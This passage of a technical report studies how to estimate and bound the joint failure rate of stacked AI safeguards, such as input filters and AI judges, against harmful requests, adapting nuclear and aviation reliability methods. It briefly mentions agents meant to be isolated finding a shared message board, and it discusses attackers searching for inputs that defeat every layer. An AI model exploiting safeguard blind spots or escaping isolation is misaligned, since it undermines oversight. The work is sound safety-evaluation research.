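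Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test, which span the top 1% to the top 0.1% when the test has 1,000 requests. They then extend the line to estimate the score that only 0.001% of requests exceed, which is about the highest score to expect among 100,000 requests.

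The main experiments tested whether models would give out information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

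They also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 requests. Predictions based on 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. But they generated only 100,000 requests per substance, so sets larger than that contained repeats. This makes the forecasts less informative about 500,000 different requests.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates, and these were accurate. However, they used 30% of a set of paraphrases to predict results for the other 70%, which was only 2.3 times as large.

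Counting only requests overstates the saving, because each request can require many trials. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. When they counted any answer containing a key term, they needed 100 to 500 answers per request, so a test of 1,000 requests would take at least 100,000 trials.

The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. The method is also harder to apply to joint failures if a filter always gives the same verdict on the same request. Every request the filter blocks then has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, which leaves no low probabilities to extrapolate from. A tester could extrapolate the filter's suspicion scores instead, but would have to show that they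 also follow a predictable curve.

### Weakening the layers

Estimating the joint failure rate takes fewer trials when each layer fails often. If the correlation between the layers' failures (φ) is 0.1, estimating the joint rate to within 50% takes about 790 trials when each layer misses 10% of requests and 152,000 when each misses 0.1%. A tester could therefore relax both layers' thresholds until each misses 10%, measure φ, and assume it is the same at the original thresholds.

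But the correlation and its causes may change as the safeguards get stronger. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, for instance, difficulty explained only about half as much of the correlation on the more strongly aligned model as on the weaker one.

The next table shows how the extrapolation can fail. It gives calculated joint failures per million requests for two imaginary stacks, with φ in brackets. In both, each layer gives every request a suspicion score and misses the requests that score below its threshold. The two scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The second stack also has a shared blind spot, the 0.05% of requests that both layers miss at any threshold.

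| Each layer misses | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32,400 (0.25) | 32,700 (0.25) |
| 1% | 1,290 (0.12) | 1,700 (0.16) |
| 0.1% | 54 (0.05) | 520 (0.52) |

At a 10% miss rate, the two stacks are so similar that telling them apart would take more than a million trials. At a 0.1% miss rate, one fails about ten times as often as the other. As the thresholds tighten, φ falls in the first stack because each layer often catches requests that only just get past the other. In the second stack, φ eventually rises because the blind spot accounts for a growing share of the remaining failures.

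If φ stays at 0.25, the predicted number of joint failures at the 0.1% miss rate is 250 per million. That is nearly five times the true number for the first stack and about half the true number for the second. If the odds ratio stays constant instead, the prediction is about six per million. The true number is nine times that for the first stack and about 90 times that for the second.

Relaxing the thresholds can make the most important failures harder to detect. In 30,000 trials at the original thresholds, the first stack would produce only one or two joint failures and the second about 16. A tester could therefore tell the two stacks apart with far fewer trials than at a 10% miss rate.

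Measuring the dependence at several thresholds is a partial check. If a tester stores both layers' scores, one test run gives the joint failure rate at every threshold. If φ changes steadily across thresholds, treating it as constant is wrong. But a trend that is smooth down to a 1% miss rate might not continue to 0.1%, and Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation.

### Savings and assumptions compared

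The savings below are relative to random sampling, for the examples or experiments described above. The suggested checks mostly rely on failures common enough to measure directly, so they can show that an assumption is wrong but can't confirm that it holds at much lower failure rates.

| Method | Saving | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the second layer only on the first layer's misses | No fewer requests, but 100 times fewer runs of the second layer if the first misses 1% | The second layer treats those requests as it would in use | Run the whole stack on some of the same requests |
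| Searching for the first layer's misses | Up to 100 times fewer requests, before counting the search | The second layer catches these misses as often as those that occur in use | Compare with a random sample of the first layer's misses |
| Importance sampling | 500 times in the example; 10 to 20 times for harmful answers (Angell and colleagues); over 800 times for rare tokens (Yang and colleagues) | The weights are correct and the test covers every important route to failure | Repeat with a differently designed test, and add ordinary inputs |
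| Multilevel splitting | About 70 times in the example, before counting the runs that vary the requests | The score leads to every important route, and the variations keep the right mix of requests | Repeat from new starting samples, and compare with random sampling on a more common failure |
| Extrapolating from the riskiest requests | 10 to 5,000 times fewer requests, but often many answers per request (Jones and colleagues) | The trend continues, and later requests come from the same distribution | Forecast the results of a larger test before running it |
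| Weakening the layers | About 190 times when going from 0.1% to 10% miss rates at a φ of 0.1 | The chosen measure of dependence stays the same as the layers get stronger | Measure it at several thresholds, down to the lowest miss rate that is affordable |

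## What can be claimed when the dependence cannot be measured?

If two safeguard layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and nobody has measured how often they fail together, their joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%. A developer who claims 1% assumes very little, while one who claims 0.01% assumes the layers fail independently or nearly so. Methods from nuclear and aviation safety allow claims in between, each by replacing the missing measurement with an assumption. They appear below roughly in order from the weakest assumption to the strongest.

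### Claims that hold under any dependence

The safest claim is that the joint failure rate is no higher than the better layer's miss rate. If a layer misses 100 of 10,000 test requests, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is about 1.2%. A developer who tests both layers and reports the lower of the two limits should calculate each at 97.5% confidence, because there are two chances for a limit to be too low.

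The claim that a pair of layers fails no more often than its better layer alone holds only if both layers face the same inputs. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, three of the four assembled pairs failed 1 to 3 percentage points more often than their better layer alone. This was possible because the search produced different prompts for each target.

Testing the assembled stack also requires no assumption about dependence, and it usually supports a stronger claim. If the two layers fail independently, 30,000 harmful requests will produce about three joint failures, which gives an upper limit of 2.6 in 10,000 on the joint failure rate. If their failures have a correlation (φ) of 0.1, there will be about 33 joint failures and the limit will be 15 in 10,000, which is still nearly seven times lower than the better layer's failure rate.

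Claiming a joint failure rate of at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 requests with no joint failures. Independent layers would produce that result only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of producing it, the stack would need a joint failure rate of about one in 134,000, 13 times lower than independence implies.

### Clean tests of separate layers

Sometimes nobody can test the whole system. At the British nuclear power stations Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, testers could get the hardware for only one component. An AI developer might similarly finish an input filter long before the model it will protect. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, calculate what we can infer about a system from failure-free tests of its components, without assuming that the components fail independently.

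For a stack, the reasoning is short. Call the joint failure rate q. Each layer fails on every request that defeats the stack, so each layer's own failure rate is at least q. If a tester runs N tests in total, some on one layer and some on the other, the chance that none of them fails is at most

(1 − q)ᴺ

This is also the chance that N tests of the whole stack produce no failures, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is again about 3/N. The limit doesn't depend on how the tester divides the tests between the layers, because in the worst case the layers always fail together, and testing either one is then as informative as testing both.

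If each of two layers passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the results support a claim that both fail together at most once in 2,000 cases. If the layers were known to be independent, the same results would support a claim of one in a million.

For other kinds of system, Bishop and Povyakalo look for the smallest combinations of component failures that bring the system down. They add up the tests on the components in each combination and use the lowest total as N. If three different programs take a majority vote, the system can fail when any two of them fail. With 1,000 clean tests of each program, N is 2,000 and the limit is 0.15%. If the 3,000 tests are split into 100, 100 and 2,800, N is 200 and the limit is 1.5%.

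This method gives a higher limit for three different programs than for three identical ones. The limit for identical programs is 0.1%, because they can only fail all together and so all 3,000 tests count. An extra assumption about how many failures the different programs share could lower the limit for different programs, but Bishop and Povyakalo think this assumption would be hard to justify without further research.

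The theorem has the usual conditions of the zero-failure bound and also requires every component test to succeed, which makes it useless for the 1% stack. The two layers have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests between them without a miss, and even 300 clean tests would only support a claim that the stack's miss rate is at most 1%. The same reasoning works when some tests fail, if the tester counts every miss by either layer as a miss of the whole stack. But 5,000 tests of each layer would produce about 100 misses in total and an upper limit of 1.2%, which is no better than the claim from testing a single layer.

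The theorem suits layers that almost never fail. Two layers that each miss one request in 100,000 have a 74% chance of passing a combined 30,000 tests. Passing them all would support a joint failure rate of one in 10,000.

### One modest belief and the least favourable prior

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior covering every possible failure rate, which few experts can specify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result after the test data are included.

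In Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the expert states a single belief: with confidence 1 − x, the failure rate is at most y. Before any testing, the worst prior that fits this puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The expected failure rate is then

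x + y − xy

Worst-case reasoning requires very high confidence. To use one in 1,000 as a conservative estimate of the failure rate, an expert must be 99.91% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Even a few successful trials help a lot, because they show that failure is not certain. For example, if an expert is 99% confident that the rate is at most 5 in 10,000, the worst-case expected rate falls from 105 in 10,000 before testing to 5.7 in 10,000 after only 50 trials without a failure.

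Now suppose the developer of the 1% stack is 95% confident that the layers fail together on at most one request in 10,000, meaning that they do at least as well as independent layers. The same method, with the better layer's 1% failure rate as a ceiling, gives a worst-case expected rate of about 6 in 10,000 before testing and 1.2 in 10,000 after 1,000 clean trials. Those trials alone would only give an upper limit of 30 in 10,000, so most of the claim comes from the developer's belief.

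The expected rate can never fall below y, however long the clean run, because the worst prior puts no probability on lower rates. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the expert also state a probability that the system has no faults. In the same example, the expected rate after 1,000 clean trials is 5.0 in 10,000 without this belief, 1.9 in 10,000 if the probability is 0.5, and 0.3 in 10,000 if it is 0.9.

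For a stack, the equivalent belief is a probability θ that joint failures are impossible, meaning that no request that can occur in use gets past both layers. Suppose the developer wants to claim a joint failure rate of at most one in 10,000. The least favourable place for the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is just above that rate, where the claim is false but the test has the least chance of exposing it. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is

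θ / (θ + (1 − θ)·0.9999ⁿ)

The table gives values calculated from this formula. Its last column instead gives the probability that the stack will handle the next 30,000 harmful requests without a joint failure, using a method from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*.

| θ | Confidence in the claim after 30,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Minimum chance that the next 30,000 are also clean |
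|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 7,500 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 29,400 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 51,400 | 48% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 75,400 | 18% |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

The two questions need different priors. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that is pessimistic for one purpose can be optimistic for another. For θ = 0.5, the prediction in the last column is lowest at a failure rate of about one in 34,000. Using the prior that was worst for the claim would give a 95% chance of another clean run instead of 83%.

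These calculations still treat the trials as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative limits that account for the assessor's doubts about that assumption.

### Is any θ above zero defensible for learned classifiers?

Once θ is small, making it ten times smaller adds only about 23,000 trials to the number needed for 95% confidence. So the exact value of θ matters less than whether a developer can justify any value above zero.

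In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) describe two situations where a claim of perfection is plausible. In one, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of code that people have checked thoroughly. In the other, the claim covers only specific kinds of failure, and a proof or rigorous check rules them out. They consider the chance of perfection negligible for large programs such as word processors.

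A learned classifier fits neither description, because it has a very large number of parameters and nobody has a complete definition of a harmful request against which to prove it correct. Bishop and colleagues distinguish the belief that a simple system may have no faults from the belief that a complex system has faults but rarely fails. Only the second is plausible for a classifier, and it doesn't justify a θ above zero.

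In the 1% stack, both layers are known to be imperfect, so θ has to be the probability that their misses never overlap. The available measurements make a complete lack of overlap hard to believe. In Yang's main comparison, all eight pairs of safeguards, including those that combined rules with an AI judge, had at least two missed actions in common. Some overlap is also likely because requests differ in difficulty.

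A weaker belief, that the failure rate is merely close to zero, would do almost as well. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest allowing for this, and *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) develops the idea as "quasi-perfection". If θ is the probability that the joint failure rate is at most one in a million, a θ of 0.5 still gives 95% confidence after 30,000 clean trials. But for two layers that each fail 1% of the time, one in a million is 100 times lower than independence implies, so a developer who gives it a 50% chance has already assumed most of what the test was meant to show.

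Perfection would be especially valuable against attackers, who can't find a joint failure that doesn't exist. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs, whereas a fault-free system stays fault-free in any use with the same range of inputs. But the clean trials may add almost nothing to the probability that joint failures are impossible. If the developer's remaining belief is in failure rates far below one in 10,000, a clean run of 30,000 trials is nearly as likely with such failures as without them. A developer who starts with θ = 0.5 could therefore be at least 95% confident that the failure rate is low and still see about a 50% chance that there are joint failures for an attacker to find.

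### A second layer that might be perfect

A belief in perfection is easier to defend when it concerns one simple layer. Littlewood and Rushby analysed a complex protection system with a simple backup that might have no faults. Their result also applies to two safeguards, A and B, where A misses a share p_A of harmful requests and B may be perfect:

1. The stack fails on a request only if both A and B fail.
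2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the request arrives. If p_A is known, learning which one it is doesn't change the chance that a randomly chosen request defeats A.

The probability that a random request gets through is therefore at most

p_A × P(B is imperfect)

This product does not require the layers to fail independently, because it already allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on every request that A misses. The calculation therefore does not use φ. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) extends the approach to systems that must respond within a time limit. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends it to a second channel that is only nearly perfect.

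If A misses 1% of harmful requests and the developer has 10% doubt that B is perfect, multiplying the two gives one in 1,000. Getting to one in 10,000 requires 99% confidence that B is perfect. Each figure is an average over two possibilities, that B is perfect and that it is not. With 10% doubt, there is a 90% chance that no harmful requests get through and a 10% chance that up to 1% of them do.

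The method doesn't help if B is an ordinary classifier with a measured miss rate of 1%. B is certainly imperfect, so the product is p_A, the same 1% the developer could claim without the method.

To qualify, a safeguard needs a short, complete definition of what it has to prevent. *CivicShield* includes a possible example, in which each chat session has a cryptographic token that lists the databases the chatbot may query. The system checks the token whatever the user has said. This check might be perfect at keeping the chatbot out of other databases, but it can't stop harmful text. A cap on payments or a rule limiting a chatbot to a list of approved answers might also qualify.

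Hand-written rules may not be simple enough. Yang's rules missed 13% of dangerous actions, many more than most of the AI judges did. Isolation can also fail, as when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board. For a request such as how to make a toxic gas at home, nobody can write a short rule that covers every harmful answer and still lets the chatbot discuss chemistry.

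### Confidence in independence

If neither layer could be perfect, the developer can state how confident they are that the layers fail together no more often than independent layers would. Littlewood and Povyakalo derive a conservative limit from such a belief in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*.

The idea is easy to apply to the 1% stack if the individual miss rates are known. Let c be the developer's confidence. If the belief is right, the joint failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and if it is wrong, the rate could be as high as 1%. The expected rate is therefore at most

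c × 0.0001 + (1 − c) × 0.01

With 90% confidence in independence, the expected joint failure rate is 10.9 in 10,000, the same as for a φ of 0.1. The two rates match because, for layers with equal miss rates, the doubt 1 − c takes the place of φ in the formula for the joint rate. A small doubt about independence therefore raises the expected rate as much as a correlation of the same size. Even with 99% confidence, the expected rate is twice the rate under independence.

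### Figures borrowed from other industries

Engineers who calculate the reliability of redundant hardware often use a beta factor, β. It is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, such as overheating, and disable the redundant components too. If two components each fail with probability p and their other failures are independent, the joint failure rate is

β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

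Bishop and Povyakalo cite the standard IEC 61508 for a typical β range of 0.01 to 0.3. For the 1% stack, that range gives joint failure rates of 2 to 30 in 10,000. Their own method in effect sets β to 1.

The published range comes from hardware, where manufacturers have failure records for many copies of the same part. It doesn't fit the measurements on AI safeguards well. The joint misses of two of Yang's AI judges, Haiku and Opus, imply a β of about 0.46, while those of his rules and Opus imply a β of about zero. The judges also missed about 10% of actions, and nobody knows whether β would be the same for judges that miss 1%. Unlike overheating, an attacker can also search for inputs that defeat both layers, which can raise β.

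Regulators can also cap the reliability a developer may claim, whatever the calculation shows. For example, British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini didn't allow anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. The same cap wouldn't prevent an unjustified claim for the 1% stack, because multiplying the two miss rates gives exactly one in 10,000, which the cap allows.

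During the licensing of Sizewell B, engineers replaced a reliability claim they couldn't support with a weaker one. According to Bishop and colleagues, the plant's software-based protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second way to shut the reactor down and could support a stronger claim. Testers ran the software through realistic demands only after licensing, and the results supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

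An AI developer could follow the same approach by claiming less reliability for the classifiers and relying more on a simpler safeguard or on limits to what the model can do. The Sizewell B figures do not apply to AI safeguards, however. One in 1,000 was enough there because of how often the plant needed its protection system and what else protected it. Attackers may also search for inputs that the classifiers will miss, whereas nothing in a reactor selects demands to defeat its protection system.

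### A correlation that nobody measured

Another common approach, used in *CivicShield*, is to assume a range of correlations and calculate the result for each. Its example is an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. The attack's estimated chances of getting past four of the design's seven layers are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.045%.

The next table compares the published results for several values of the correlation factor ρ with values calculated from the paper's formula, which combines the product with the worst layer's rate of 30%.

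| ρ | Published success rate | Calculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The published figures are about two to three times the calculated ones. The last published figure also exceeds 5%, the most that the stack could miss under any dependence if each estimate applies to every attack. The formula also exceeds this limit at ρ = 1, where it gives the worst layer's miss rate of 30%, although the best layer would still stop 95% of attacks.

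The 5% estimate for human reviewers is doubtful because they mostly see conversations that the other layers flag. An attack that gets past the other three layers may never reach a reviewer. Without the reviewers, the product is 0.9%, 20 times the headline figure, before allowing for any correlation.

*CivicShield* also estimates that common causes account for at most 15% of failures, because only about one of eight attack families would work regardless of how a layer detects attacks. But the number of families is weak evidence of how often each occurs, and an attacker can choose to use only the one that works.

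The design's simulation included 40 gradually escalating attacks, and its four automated layers detected all of them. That result is consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 7% by the zero-failure bound, so the test couldn't distinguish between the first three rows of the table even if the simulated attacks were realistic. The paper acknowledges that ρ is only an estimate and proposes measuring how the layers' failures correlate.

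For the 1% stack, the same formula gives 4 to 25 joint failures in 10,000 as ρ goes from 0.3 to 0.7. Such a range can show a developer how much the estimate depends on the correlation. It bounds the joint failure rate only if the developer has evidence that ρ lies within the assumed range.

### Two arguments about one model

A safety case with two argument legs has a similar problem, but more trials can only help with one of them. Suppose the first leg is that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the second is that the safeguards would hold if it could. If an assessor has 10% doubt about each leg, the chance that both are unsound could be anything from zero to 10%. Bishop and colleagues mention a 1996 British defence standard that recommended two-legged arguments to increase confidence, but gave no guidance on how much they increase it.

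Trials can put an upper limit on how often the safeguards fail. The claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability can then serve as the possibly perfect layer, because a model without the ability won't provide dangerous help even when every safeguard fails. Suppose the safeguards' joint failure rate is one in 10,000 and the assessor sees a 10% chance that the model has the ability. By Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning, the chance that a random harmful request gets dangerous help is at most one in 100,000.

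That calculation treats the stack's failure rate as known. In practice, one mistake could make both legs look sound. Suppose half of the 10% doubt comes from the possibility that the test questions are too easy to reveal either the model's ability or the safeguards' failures, and that in this case the stack really misses 1% of harmful requests. The expected rate is then

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 5 in 10,000

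This is about 50 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the questions are flawed. More trials with the same kind of questions would not reduce that chance, so the assessor would need separate evidence about the questions, such as whether they reveal dangerous abilities in a model known to have them.
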